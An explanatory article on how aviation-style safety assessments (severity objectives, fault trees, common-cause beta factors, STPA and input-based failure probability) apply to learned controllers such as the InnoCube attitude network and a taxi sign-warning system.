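# Safety assessment of learned controllers: failure probability, operator recovery and independence of failures

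## What does a safety assessment have to show?

A safety assessment is an analysis engineers use to show, before a machine enters service, that its failures will cause harm rarely enough to be acceptable. Civil aviation has a very explicit method for this, and nuclear plants, chemical works and road vehicles have their own methods built on similar ideas. The aviation method was developed for hardware that wears out and software that people write line by line. Engineers have now begun to put functions that a computer fitted to data into the control loop, and it is not obvious which part of the method applies to them.

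### Learned components and learned controllers

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues at NASA and a contractor, 2024) defines the model at the component's core as a mathematical formula produced by applying a learning algorithm to data. The component also includes the hardware and software that run the model, the processing that prepares its inputs, and the processing that converts its raw outputs into a form the rest of the system can use. The paper concentrates on static models, which stop learning before they enter service, so engineers test the same version that flies. It also requires a description of the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the component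 has to work and from which its data should come.

A learned controller is a learned component whose output steers a machine or process, or directly informs the people who do. On 30 October 2025, a neural network turned InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite, to a commanded orientation. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tried out actions in a simulator and shifted towards those that earned a higher score. Once a second, it takes in 39 numbers, including the pointing error and the rotation rates, and returns a torque command for each of three reaction wheels, the motorised flywheels that turn the satellite. On the first manoeuvre, InnoCube came within one degree of its target on every axis after 114 seconds. On later manoeuvres, the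 wheels sometimes took up to 20 seconds to respond after switching on. The simulator had never included this delay, but the network handled it. A separate component, the safety monitor, watches the controller and switches it off if, for instance, the satellite spins too fast.

Aircraft examples are still experimental. Boeing has demonstrated machine-learning systems for automated taxiing and runway safety on a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center, as Warwick reported in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is a partner in the project, which Boeing says is partly meant to try out the requirements that such systems will have to meet. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a simpler, hypothetical system that makes the method easier to follow. In this system,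 a network looks for No Entry signs in video from a forward-facing camera and warns the pilots when their taxiing aircraft approaches a prohibited area.

### From functions to safety objectives

The usual guide for large transport aeroplanes in the United States is *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B. It has no legal force, and a manufacturer may propose another way to comply with the same regulation.

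Engineers start a safety assessment by listing the system's functions, before they consider its parts. For each function, they ask what would happen to the aeroplane if the function stopped, or if it continued but did the wrong thing. This identifies the failure conditions, which are harmful states of the whole aeroplane, in a given phase of flight and given surroundings, caused by one or more failures. The engineers rank each failure condition by severity, which determines its safety objective, the highest average probability that the regulator will accept. They then divide the objective among the parts of a proposed design and check whether the design can meet it, often with a fault tree, a diagram that traces the failure condition down to the events that could cause it.

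| Severity | Effect on the aeroplane and people aboard | Effect on the crew | Must be no more frequent than | Order of magnitude per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | No requirement | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins; discomfort | Slightly more work | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins; distress, possibly injuries | Significantly more work, or less efficiency | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
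| Hazardous | Much smaller margins; serious or fatal injury to a few people | Too much work or distress to perform reliably | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, normally with loss of the aeroplane | Death or incapacitation | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

The figures are averages over a fleet. The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the expected number of occurrences of the failure condition over the life of all aeroplanes of a type, divided by their total flight hours. If a type flies 100 million hours, a catastrophic failure condition with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is expected 0.1 times. This fits the verbal definition of "extremely improbable", which is that the condition is not anticipated on any aeroplane of that type during its life. A calculated result up to three times the figure can still pass at the two strictest levels,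 and the FAA asks for no calculation for minor failure conditions.

The strictest figure, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British certifying authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for systems. Checking the sum over every hazard proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aeroplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA keeps the number because aeroplanes designed under it, together with engineering judgement, have proved acceptably safe in service. That record comes almost entirely from conventional systems, so it supports the figure as a target but is not evidence that a learned controller can reach it.

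The severity of a failure depends more on how a component is used than on the component itself. In Pai's example, both the loss of the warning and a false warning count as minor because the main protection is still a pilot looking out of the window. If the same network applied the brakes with nobody watching, its failures would have to be ranked again. Failure conditions for the whole aeroplane do not depend on how engineers implement a function, so a learned controller that takes over a function must meet that function's existing safety objectives, which are not relaxed because the technology is new.

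No single failure, whatever its probability, may cause a catastrophic failure condition. Designers have to assume that any one element can fail on any one flight, even if it has an excellent record, and make sure that the aeroplane would survive. The few exceptions include failure modes that any experienced person would agree do not happen, but the FAA forbids the use of probabilities to argue for that exception. The FAA also counts several failures as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

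### Random failures, systematic failures and software

Random failures include sticking relays and worn bearings. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will stick, but a manufacturer with enough relays in service can give the failure rate. A systematic failure is part of the design and recurs whenever the same conditions trigger it. The classic example is a wrong sign in an equation. InnoCube has a milder one, in which its reaction wheels can give badly wrong speed readings whenever they turn slower than about 350 revolutions per minute. This limitation was discovered before launch and was not caused by wear.

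The FAA makes a similar distinction between failures and errors. A failure is an occurrence after which a part "no longer functions as intended". An error is a mistake by a pilot, mechanic or designer, which may cause a failure but does not itself count as one. The probabilities in the table apply only to hazards that are "statistically controllable", such as a relay sticking. A wrong sign in a program causes trouble every time its trigger occurs and at no other time, so a rate for it would be the rate of the trigger. Duplication also helps less with such a mistake, because a second copy of the program repeats it when given the same inputs, whereas a second relay will probably not stick in the same hour as the first.

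Engineers could find design errors in simple equipment by testing everything. For complex systems, the FAA explains, they may be unable to determine all the states, or the number of tests needed may be impractical. They instead use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work on requirements, design and verification that gives adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors. This work is more rigorous when a malfunction could have more severe effects. Engineers express the rigour as a development assurance level, which for airborne software ranges from A, for potentially catastrophic effects, to E, for no effect.

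The assessment therefore gives a flight computer's circuit boards a failure rate and its code a level. Pai notes that the software guidelines avoid failure probabilities on purpose, and that in conventional systems only hardware receives a numerical share of a safety objective. A level is evidence that the software was developed carefully, and nobody has a formula for converting level A into a failure probability of 10⁻⁹. This arrangement is tolerable because the software can be traced to its requirements. Developers must connect each function to a written requirement and show by test that the software meets it, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. When such a program malfunctions, an engineer can usually find the faulty line of code or the missing requirement.

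### Why a learned component fits neither treatment

The early steps of a safety assessment still work well when the controller is learned. The FAA gives the example of windshear prediction, where the software may be very complex but the possible failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. Analysts can describe the failures of a learned taxi system in much the same way, without referring to its internals, and rank them as usual. It is harder to show that the design meets its objectives.

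The processor that runs a network gets a failure rate like any other hardware, but the network does not wear out. Pai points out that a static model is deterministic, so if it misreads an image once, it will misread that same image for as long as it is in service. That makes the misreading systematic, which seems to call for development assurance.

On the InnoCube satellite, the controller is stored in a file of about 105 kilobytes that contains the layout of the network and its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. An ordinary program reads the file and does the arithmetic. Reviewers could trace every line of that program to a requirement and prove it free of bugs, and they would still not know whether the satellite will turn the right way, because the program's behavior depends on the file, which operators can switch from the ground. No single weight corresponds to a requirement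 such as "slow down near the target", and there is no line to correct when the output is wrong. Engineers can change the data, the scoring or the design of the network and train again, but the new version may then behave differently in places where the old one was right.

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed whether existing aerospace standards are compatible with machine learning and outlined what a new standard would need. As of September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to public comments on its first proposed AI rules, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

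A more basic problem is that the definition of failure quoted above assumes the part used to work and now does not. A learned component can do harm without such a change. Suppose that in Pai's example the lens is clean, the processor is working and the code is correct, but the network misses a No Entry sign half in shadow. The network is working exactly as it did when it passed its tests, but it is not good enough for that image. This is a performance insufficiency, or harm without a fault.

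Sometimes this is an ordinary design error. The first version of the InnoCube network was trained without a limit on how fast the satellite could rotate. Before the first test in orbit, the project set a limit of 20 degrees per second, because faster rotation stresses the flexible antenna rods and degrades communication. The network could have exceeded that limit when turning towards a distant target, while doing exactly what its training had rewarded. Djebko and colleagues were able to identify the missing requirement and correct the problem by training the network further with a penalty on rotation above 10 degrees per second.

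Other cases involve no such mistake. A model learns from a sample of its operating domain, and the true relation between inputs and correct outputs is usually unknown, so even a careful process can produce a model that is wrong on some unsampled inputs. Pai calls this imperfect generalisation and counts every incorrect response as a failure. These errors are more like the variation in a manufacturing process than like a bug, and how much they matter depends on what the camera encounters in operation. The network is deterministic, but its inputs vary, so failure can still be treated as a matter of probability. Pai expects regulators to ask for both a development assurance level and a numerical share of the safety objective.

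The failure probability is only part of the case, because few designs rely on a learned controller alone. InnoCube has a monitor, and after a shutdown the satellite can drift safely because its solar panels keep it powered while it tumbles. An aeroplane on final approach has no such safe state, so the monitor needs a second controller to hand over to, or a crew able to take over in time. If the backup tends to fail on the same inputs as the learned controller, the applicant cannot show independence. The two failures then count as a single failure, which must not be catastrophic, however improbable it is. An assessment therefore has to show how often the learned controller fails, including when nothing is broken; who or what catches the failure; and whether the controller and its backup fail independently.

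## How do fault trees handle shared causes of failure?

Designers usually meet the strictest safety objectives through redundancy. More than one part can do the same job, so harm requires several failures at once. Engineers use fault trees to find which combinations of failures would cause harm and how probable those combinations are. The probabilities are easy to calculate if the failures are independent, but independence is hard to show, especially when two of the parts learned their behaviour from data.

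### Gates, basic events and cut sets

An analyst draws a fault tree from the top down, starting with a failure condition as the top event. The analyst then adds the events that could cause it, the causes of those events, and so on, stopping at basic events. Two kinds of gate connect the levels. An OR gate means that any one of the lower events causes the upper one, while an AND gate means that all of them have to occur.

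Pai's analysis includes a hypothetical taxiing system that warns pilots of No Entry signs. Suppose a designer adds a second channel, so that each channel has its own processor and trained network but one camera feeds both. The top event, that the crew gets no warning near a prohibited area, occurs if the camera fails OR if channel A AND channel B both stay silent. A channel stays silent if its processor stops OR its network misses the sign.

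Multiplying this out gives every combination that is enough to cause the top event. These combinations are the cut sets, and a cut set is minimal if it contains no event that it could do without. The doubled system has five:

- the camera
- both processors
- processor A and network B
- network A and processor B
- both networks

The list of cut sets is useful even before anyone assigns probabilities. The camera is a cut set by itself, so its failure alone is enough to cause the top event. If that event were catastrophic, this would rule out the design, however reliable the camera is.

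To get a probability for an OR gate, analysts add the probabilities of its inputs, which is accurate enough when all of them are small. An AND gate needs more care. The general rule, as Rausand sets out in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides on risk assessment, is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A).

Events A and B are independent if knowing that A has happened does not change the probability of B. Only then can the analyst replace P(B|A) with P(B) and multiply it by P(A) to get the probability that both happen. In safety work the dependence is usually positive, meaning that one failure makes the other more likely, so multiplying P(A) by P(B) gives too low a probability. Dependence can also be negative, as when two machines heat or shake each other and the breakdown of one improves conditions for the other.

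### Latent failures and exposure time

Some failures, called latent failures, go unnoticed when they happen. For example, a backup pump can seize and the aeroplane will fly normally until the main pump stops. For these failures, the length of the flight matters less than the exposure time, which is the time between one confirmation that the item works and the next. If the item has a constant failure rate λ and an exposure time T, the probability that it has failed by the end of that time is about λT.

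In an FAA example, flights last 2.5 hours. One part has a latent failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, so its failure probability is 4 × 10⁻³. The failure that would combine with it has a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight. The probability of both failures is therefore 10⁻⁹ per flight. An automatic check every ten hours would lower that to 10⁻¹¹ without changing the parts.

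The FAA sets two extra limits for catastrophic failure conditions caused by just two failures, one of which can stay hidden for more than one flight. If the hidden failure has already occurred, the remaining risk must be no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The probability of the hidden failure must not exceed one in a thousand. The seven cut sets in the FAA's example add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. This total meets the objective for a catastrophic failure condition, but three of the cut sets break one of the extra limits. A system can therefore meet the overall objective even though, on some flights, one more failure would cause an accident.

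Exposure time fits a learned component badly. If network A cannot recognise a No Entry sign half in shadow, it has had that weakness since training. A self-test at power-up would not find this weakness, although it would find a dead processor. The probability of a miss depends on how often the aircraft meets such signs and does not grow with the hours since the last check.

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

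Rausand explains a common-cause failure by a root cause, which is why one item failed, and a coupling factor, which is why others failed with it. Analysts can find coupling factors by looking for similarities between the items, such as the same design, software, location, procedures or maintenance staff. The failures need not be simultaneous. Damp air in a production room may ruin several gas detectors weeks apart, and this still counts as a common-cause failure if nobody tests them in between.

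When analysts can name the shared cause, they add it to the tree as a basic event. Rausand gives the example of two pressure sensors in a process plant. Each can fail by itself, but solids can also plug their shared pipe connection, or a technician can miscalibrate both. Each shared cause goes under an OR gate beside the pair of independent failures, where it forms a cut set of its own.

Nobody can name every shared cause, and the usual way to account for the rest is the beta factor. Let each of two similar channels fail with total probability Q, and let β be the fraction of those failures that take out the other channel as well. Each channel then has

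- a shared part, βQ
- an independent part, (1 − β)Q.

The system fails if the shared cause strikes or if both channels fail independently. Leaving out the tiny overlap between these two possibilities,

P(system fails) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]².

With Q = 10⁻³ and independent channels, β is zero and the result is 10⁻⁶. With β = 5%, the shared part is 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the independent part is (0.95 × 10⁻³)², or about 0.09 × 10⁻⁵. The total is 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, some fifty times worse. Almost all of it comes from the shared part, which a third channel does nothing to reduce:

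| β | Two channels, both must fail | Three channels, all must fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference paper, argues that no amount of redundancy can bring the failure probability below that of the common cause. Jones estimates that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures and finds that adding identical units beyond the second or third usually helps little.

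The relative error from assuming independence also grows as the channels become more reliable. For two channels, the ratio of the true failure probability to the one calculated by assuming independence is roughly 1 + β/Q. With β = 5%, this ratio is 51 at Q = 10⁻³ and about 5,000 at Q = 10⁻⁵. Designers therefore depend more on the independence argument when they aim for very low failure probabilities.

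Assuming that failures are independent can help reduce the amount of test data a safety case needs. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety case for a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away. In a simplified illustration, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Werling and colleagues assume that the sensors fail independently because they work on different physical principles, and calculate from these counts a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the vote. Supporting the same figure by testing the whole system as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops, so the design and the assumptions together reduce the data needed by a factor of 100.

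This saving depends on the sensors failing independently. A typical sensor in the illustration misses about two pedestrians in 1,000. If 5% of those misses also defeated a second sensor, for instance in heavy rain, that would add 10⁻⁴ to the calculated failure probability and make it about ten times higher. A thousand encounters are too few to reveal such an overlap. Werling and colleagues assume independence for a first analysis, and their framework has a separate validation step for dependent performance.

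### Where beta factors come from

Karl Fleming proposed the beta factor for nuclear plants in 1974 and meant analysts to estimate it from operating records. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2023) traces 20 models back to his proposal. Some still rely on failure records, while others use expert scores for a system's defences against shared causes, because most industries have few records.

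The best-known scoring method is the checklist in part 6 of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It has 37 questions according to *Facilitating β-Factor Estimation for Common Cause Failures of Safety-Related System* (Govardhan Rao, 2024), and about 40 according to Rausand. The questions cover physical separation, diversity, the maturity of the design, the use of failure data, maintenance procedures, training, and control and testing of the environment. Each "yes" earns points set by engineering judgement, and a table converts the total into a beta between 0.5% and 5% for the logic unit, or between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves.

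Even the best score on that checklist gives a beta far too high for a catastrophic failure condition. If two channels each fail with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour, beta must be about 0.01% for their joint failure probability to reach 10⁻⁹ per hour. The lowest value in the table is 0.5%, fifty times as high.

According to *Typical Common Cause?*, a practitioner's blog post, engineers of industrial safety systems typically set beta at 2 to 5%. Field data suggest that this is optimistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) derived beta factors from some 12,000 maintenance notifications at six onshore and offshore petroleum facilities, and its values were higher than those in many earlier data sources. Since shared failures dominate the total, a beta that is too low by a factor of three makes the calculated failure probability too low by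 nearly the same factor. The equipment in the study was mostly valves, detectors and transmitters, which engineers have installed in large numbers for decades. If their judgement was too optimistic for these, it deserves less trust for a component with no service history.

The beta-factor model assumes that each failure affects either one channel or all of them, so it can't represent a shared cause that disables only two of three. Rausand also points out an odd side effect. If an engineer removes a shared cause and lowers beta accordingly, but leaves the total failure rate unchanged, the model's rate of independent failures goes up.

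Two refinements deal with partial losses. In the alpha-factor model, analysts count failure events by how many items each one disabled. Suppose there were 100 failure events in groups of three channels, of which 95 disabled one channel, 4 disabled two and 1 disabled all three. The alpha factors are 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. In the multiple-Greek-letter model, analysts count failed channels instead of events. There were 95 + 8 + 3 = 106 channel failures, and 11 of them occurred in events that disabled more than one channel, so β is about 10%. Of those 11, three belonged to the triple failure, so a second parameter, γ, is about 27%. An analyst who used only β would predict more than three times as many total losses as occurred. Both refinements need more data than the plain beta factor, and for new technology even one parameter is hard to estimate.

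### A beta factor for software

IEC 61508 provides a method for handling shared causes of failure in hardware. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, tried to extend it to software. In their account, only a difference in inputs or surroundings can keep identical copies of a program from failing together, because it may stop a trigger from reaching every copy.

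Shorthill and colleagues studied the automatic shutdown function of a nuclear reactor. Eight identical processors, two in each of four divisions, compare sensor readings with limits and decide whether to shut the reactor down. All eight run the same program, but each division has its own sensors. The researchers therefore placed each processor in two groups, one containing all eight processors and one containing only the two in its division, and gave each group its own beta.

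They scored the groups on eight points, using an older checklist with new weights. They replaced physical separation with similarity of inputs, because distance does not protect a program from a trigger that arrives through its data. They gave the most weight to software diversity and input similarity, and raised the highest possible beta from 0.3 to 0.999. For the group of eight, the hardware beta was 0.045 and the software beta was 0.429. For a pair within a division, the software beta was 0.568. The two software values sum to 0.997, so only 0.3% of a processor's software failure probability remained independent of every other processor.

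With a beta of 0.429, the two channels in the earlier example would fail together with a probability of 4.3 × 10⁻⁴. Adding the second channel would cut the failure probability by little more than half, compared with a factor of a thousand if the channels failed independently. The direction of this result is surely right, but no operating data support the value of 0.429. Shorthill and colleagues chose the weights so that low diversity would produce a high beta, and they observe that the outcome matches their assumptions. The checklist is somewhat useful because it makes a judgement explicit and repeatable, but nobody has tested whether 0.429 is closer to the truth than 0.2 or 0.8.

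Someone could write a similar checklist for trained models, and parts of it would be straightforward. An assessor can establish whether two networks share a camera, image processing, training data or starting weights, whether one team labelled the examples for both, and whether one list of operating conditions guided the collection of both data sets. These are coupling factors in Rausand's sense. "Similarity of inputs" applies almost unchanged, since both networks in the doubled taxiing system receive the same picture of the half-shadowed sign.

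The assessor could not say how many points a difference between two networks is worth. Engineers know why separate power supplies help, because they know how a power supply fails and what else its failure can affect. Nobody has comparable knowledge of why a network misses a particular sign. Two networks with different layouts and separate photographs would score well for diversity but might still miss the same signs, because those signs are hard to see. A checklist cannot settle whether they do, so the networks have to be tested on real inputs. The current method in IEC 61508, which dates from 2010, has no place for such questions, and Govardhan Rao notes that it provides no means of adding defences for newer technologies.

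### Independence as an argument

Aviation regulators want an explanation of why failures are independent, regardless of the probability calculated from the fault tree. The FAA warns that assessments often assume independence that may not exist, and it divides the search for dependent failures into three studies.

Zonal safety analysis examines the aeroplane compartment by compartment. Two systems that are unconnected on the wiring diagram may still run through the same bay, where a leak or a badly routed cable in one can damage the other. Analysts look at how equipment is placed, how neighbouring systems can interfere with each other, and what mistakes installers and mechanics could make.

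Particular risk analysis starts from events outside the systems, such as fire, a burst tyre, a bird strike, lightning or fragments from a broken rotating machine. For each one, analysts trace everything it could damage, at the same time or in sequence.

In a common mode analysis, analysts have to confirm that events combined as independent in the fault tree really are independent. The analysis covers errors in specification, design, manufacture, installation and maintenance, as well as environmental factors and component failures. The FAA's list of possible common causes also includes sensors that supply data to several systems.

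For the doubled taxiing system, the first two studies would be much the same as for any electronics. Engineers can put the processors in different bays and give them separate power. Through common mode analysis, they would quickly find the shared camera, and adding a second camera would remove that cut set. The cut set in which networks A and B both miss the sign would remain. To justify the AND gate above it, the applicant would have to show that nothing in the specification, the data or the training makes both networks fail on the same signs. Reviewers can at least compare the designs of two handwritten programs to look for a common mistake, but they cannot do the equivalent with two files of weights.

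The FAA defines a single failure to include any set of failures "that cannot be shown to be independent from each other". The applicant must therefore show that the two networks fail independently, and the regulator does not have to find a shared cause. If the applicant cannot show this, the two network failures under the AND gate become one basic event, which is a cut set by itself. Because no single failure may lead to a catastrophic failure condition, the applicant can then claim no credit for the second network against a catastrophic outcome.

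A small beta factor is not enough where a shared failure would destroy the aeroplane, because the FAA does not allow a single event to do so at any probability. A calculated shared failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour would meet the numerical objective, but the tree would still contain such an event. The FAA has no such ban for hazardous failure conditions, so a defensible beta could in principle help show that a design meets the objective for that level. For example, two channels that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, with a beta of 1%, would fail together at a rate of about 10⁻⁷, which is that objective.

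An applicant might argue instead that both networks fail only in rare circumstances. Under a narrow FAA allowance, a single failure need not count as catastrophic if the conditions that make it so are extremely remote, around 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Low sun on a taxiway is far more common than that. For conditions that the aeroplane is designed to meet, analysts should normally use a probability of 1.

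Analysts may use smaller figures for some conditions, such as 10⁻² per flight for a crosswind above 20 knots during take-off and landing, and multiply them by the probability of a system failure. The FAA adds that the condition and the failure must then be independent, or the analyst must account for the link. A crosswind does not affect whether a relay fails, but it may cause a controller to fail if the controller saw few crosswind landings in training. Multiplying the two probabilities would then understate the risk, because the controller is more likely to fail in that wind than in other conditions.

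### Accidents in which nothing fails

Fault trees trace harm back to failures. Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises the more basic objection that many accidents in modern systems have no failed component. Each part meets its specification, but the combination is unsafe. A standard example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Most likely, the legs jolted as they unfolded, and the touchdown sensors sent a brief signal that the software treated as a landing, so it shut down the engines well above the surface. The legs moved as expected and the program followed its requirements, so more reliable legs or a second copy of the program would not have prevented the loss.

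Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first list the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. For each command, they consider four ways it could be unsafe. The controller may not give it when it is needed, may give it when it does harm, may give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or may stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for reasons a command could be unsafe, such as missing feedback or a controller with an incorrect model of the situation.

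STPA suits learned controllers well, because many of their dangerous actions are not failures in the ordinary sense. The first InnoCube network, for example, could have spun the satellite too fast without any malfunction. A fault tree analyst who wrote a basic event called "controller fails" could easily have overlooked that. STPA would have required the analyst to consider what happens if the torque command continues too long.

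Defenders of the older methods reply that STPA serves a different purpose. The FAA's assessment already covers more than broken parts. Its review of functions includes normal system responses to unusual external conditions, and its definition of a failure condition covers errors as well as failures. In 1998 an industry working group warned that techniques for simple systems might not adequately cover highly integrated ones, and the FAA and applicants then relied more on development assurance and on analysis across interacting systems. A fault tree can also contain an event such as "sensor signals touchdown while legs unfold", if somebody has thought of it. STPA is a systematic way to find such events, but it produces no probabilities, so it cannot show whether a design meets an objective of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

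Systems-theoretic hazard analysis and fault trees can also be used in sequence. In the reactor study, Shorthill and colleagues used a systems-theoretic hazard analysis to find the groups of processors that could fail together, and then a beta factor to estimate how often they would. This answers the objection that fault trees are useless for software-heavy systems, but it does not fully answer Leveson, who is also concerned about how people use the result. The probability at the top of a tree covers only the events inside it, and for a learned controller, dangerous interactions that nobody has listed may well contribute more risk than the listed failures.

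## Can a learned component be given a failure probability?

To calculate the probability of a fault tree's top event, an analyst needs a probability for every basic event beneath it. A processor's manufacturer can supply a failure rate, but nobody can supply one for the event "the network misses the sign". The network's errors are systematic, so engineers who want to define a failure probability for it have to base it on the randomness of its inputs.

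### Where chance enters

For a model that no longer learns, Pai defines the failure probability as

P(failure) = Σ P(x) · w(x).

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. P(x) is the probability that x comes next in operation, and w(x) is 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. w(x) does not change after training, so only P(x) involves chance.

Suppose a network misses every No Entry sign that is half in shadow and detects all the rest. At an airport where 2% of the No Entry signs an aircraft encounters are half in shadow, its failure probability is 0.02. At an airport where low sun raises that share to 10%, the same network has a failure probability of 0.1. The failure probability therefore depends on both the network and its operating domain. To describe that domain, engineers have to state how often each condition occurs as well as list the conditions. The failure probability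 changes if those frequencies drift.

Machine-learning researchers call this quantity the generalisation error when they score each wrong answer as one and each right answer as zero. They cannot calculate it exactly because they do not know P(x), but they can estimate it from the error rate on a representative test set.

The definition is older than machine learning. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the same formula for conventional safety software. A fixed program is as deterministic as a fixed network, but an assessor does not know which inputs trigger its faults or which inputs will occur. Its reliability depends on how often operation triggers the faults. In a study of IBM software that Zhao cites, about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures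 a year, whereas removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

The formula also requires somebody to decide whether each answer is wrong. This is easy for a sign detector. For a controller like the one on the InnoCube satellite, no single torque command is right or wrong, and each command changes the satellite's attitude and therefore the next input. An analyst can instead treat a whole manoeuvre as one input. Then x is the starting attitude, the rotation and the target, and w(x) is 1 if the satellite ends up pointing the wrong way or spins too fast. What counts as one input also matters for a sign detector, because pilots need one warning per sign, while the network gives an answer for every image.

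### The emergency braking example

The taxi warning in Pai's example is part of an aircraft emergency braking system, but the analysis does not cover the braking. The network checks each image for a No Entry sign, and a short program confirms the sign if the network detects it in enough images. The system and many of its numbers come from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024).

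The top event of the fault tree is a malfunction of the warning, a minor failure condition with an objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Its causes include random hardware failures, a malfunction of the cockpit's flight warning system and a malfunction of the braking controller. The controller can malfunction because the learned component confirms a sign that is not there or fails to confirm one that is there. Pai calculates a probability only for the failures to confirm. As is standard, the tree has no events for logic errors in the ordinary software, but it departs from standard practice by including a basic event for insufficient performance of the learned component.

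Dmitriev and colleagues allowed a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs. They halved it because they assumed that an average flight lasts four hours and encounters two No Entry signs. Pai keeps the result as the objective for the learned component, which may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations.

The component has 12 images in which to confirm a sign. Detection starts no more than 85 metres from the sign, and the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second. At that speed, it covers 46 metres during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking at 6 m/s². That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the 12 images.

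The program confirms a sign if at least 6 of the 12 images produce a detection, in any order. The component therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. Let p be the probability of a miss in one image. If the misses are independent, their number follows a binomial distribution, and

P(no confirmation) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12.

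With p = 0.124, this comes to the objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai leaves a margin and sets the limit at 0.1. The case of exactly seven misses then contributes 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the other cases bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the objective. The network therefore needs a recall (the share of real signs that it detects) of at least 0.9. If the program required 7 detections, the total would rise to 5.4 × 10⁻⁴, above the objective. Requiring only 5 would lower it to 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, but false detections could then set off a warning more easily, a risk that the calculation leaves out.

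According to Pai, Dmitriev and colleagues originally set a looser limit, allowing a miss probability of 0.19 per image with a threshold of 5 detections. They used a Poisson distribution, though they acknowledged that a binomial one would be more precise. For their values, the binomial formula gives 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, twice the objective. Pai also corrects their fault tree, in which a missing warning was equivalent to losing the warning function. The two differ because a performance insufficiency can leave a warning missing while the function is still available.

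The vote over 12 images makes a mediocre network look very safe. If the objective were ten thousand times stricter, at 2 × 10⁻⁸, the highest acceptable value of p would fall only from 0.124 to about 0.031. This benefit depends on the misses being independent.

### Twelve images of the same sign

The 12 images show one sign, through one camera, within about 1.2 seconds. If the sign is half in shadow in the first image, it almost certainly still is in the twelfth. Pai concedes that the images are correlated and that a deterministic network's answers must be correlated as well, so the binomial formula's independence assumption does not hold.

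In the extreme case, the network either detects a sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. The vote then achieves nothing, and the component fails with probability 0.1. That is 500 times the objective and 2,000 times the calculated 5 × 10⁻⁵. Milder patterns also break the objective. In every row of the following table, the network misses the sign in 10% of images on average, so it meets the limit of 0.1:

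| Pattern of misses | Probability that the component fails to confirm a sign |
|---|---|
| Independent misses, equally likely for every sign | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The network misses 1% of signs in every image, and the others in 9.1% of images | 1.0 × 10⁻² |
| The network misses 10% of signs in half the images, and the others in 5.6% of images | 3.9 × 10⁻² |
| The network misses 10% of signs in every image, and never misses the others | 1.0 × 10⁻¹ |

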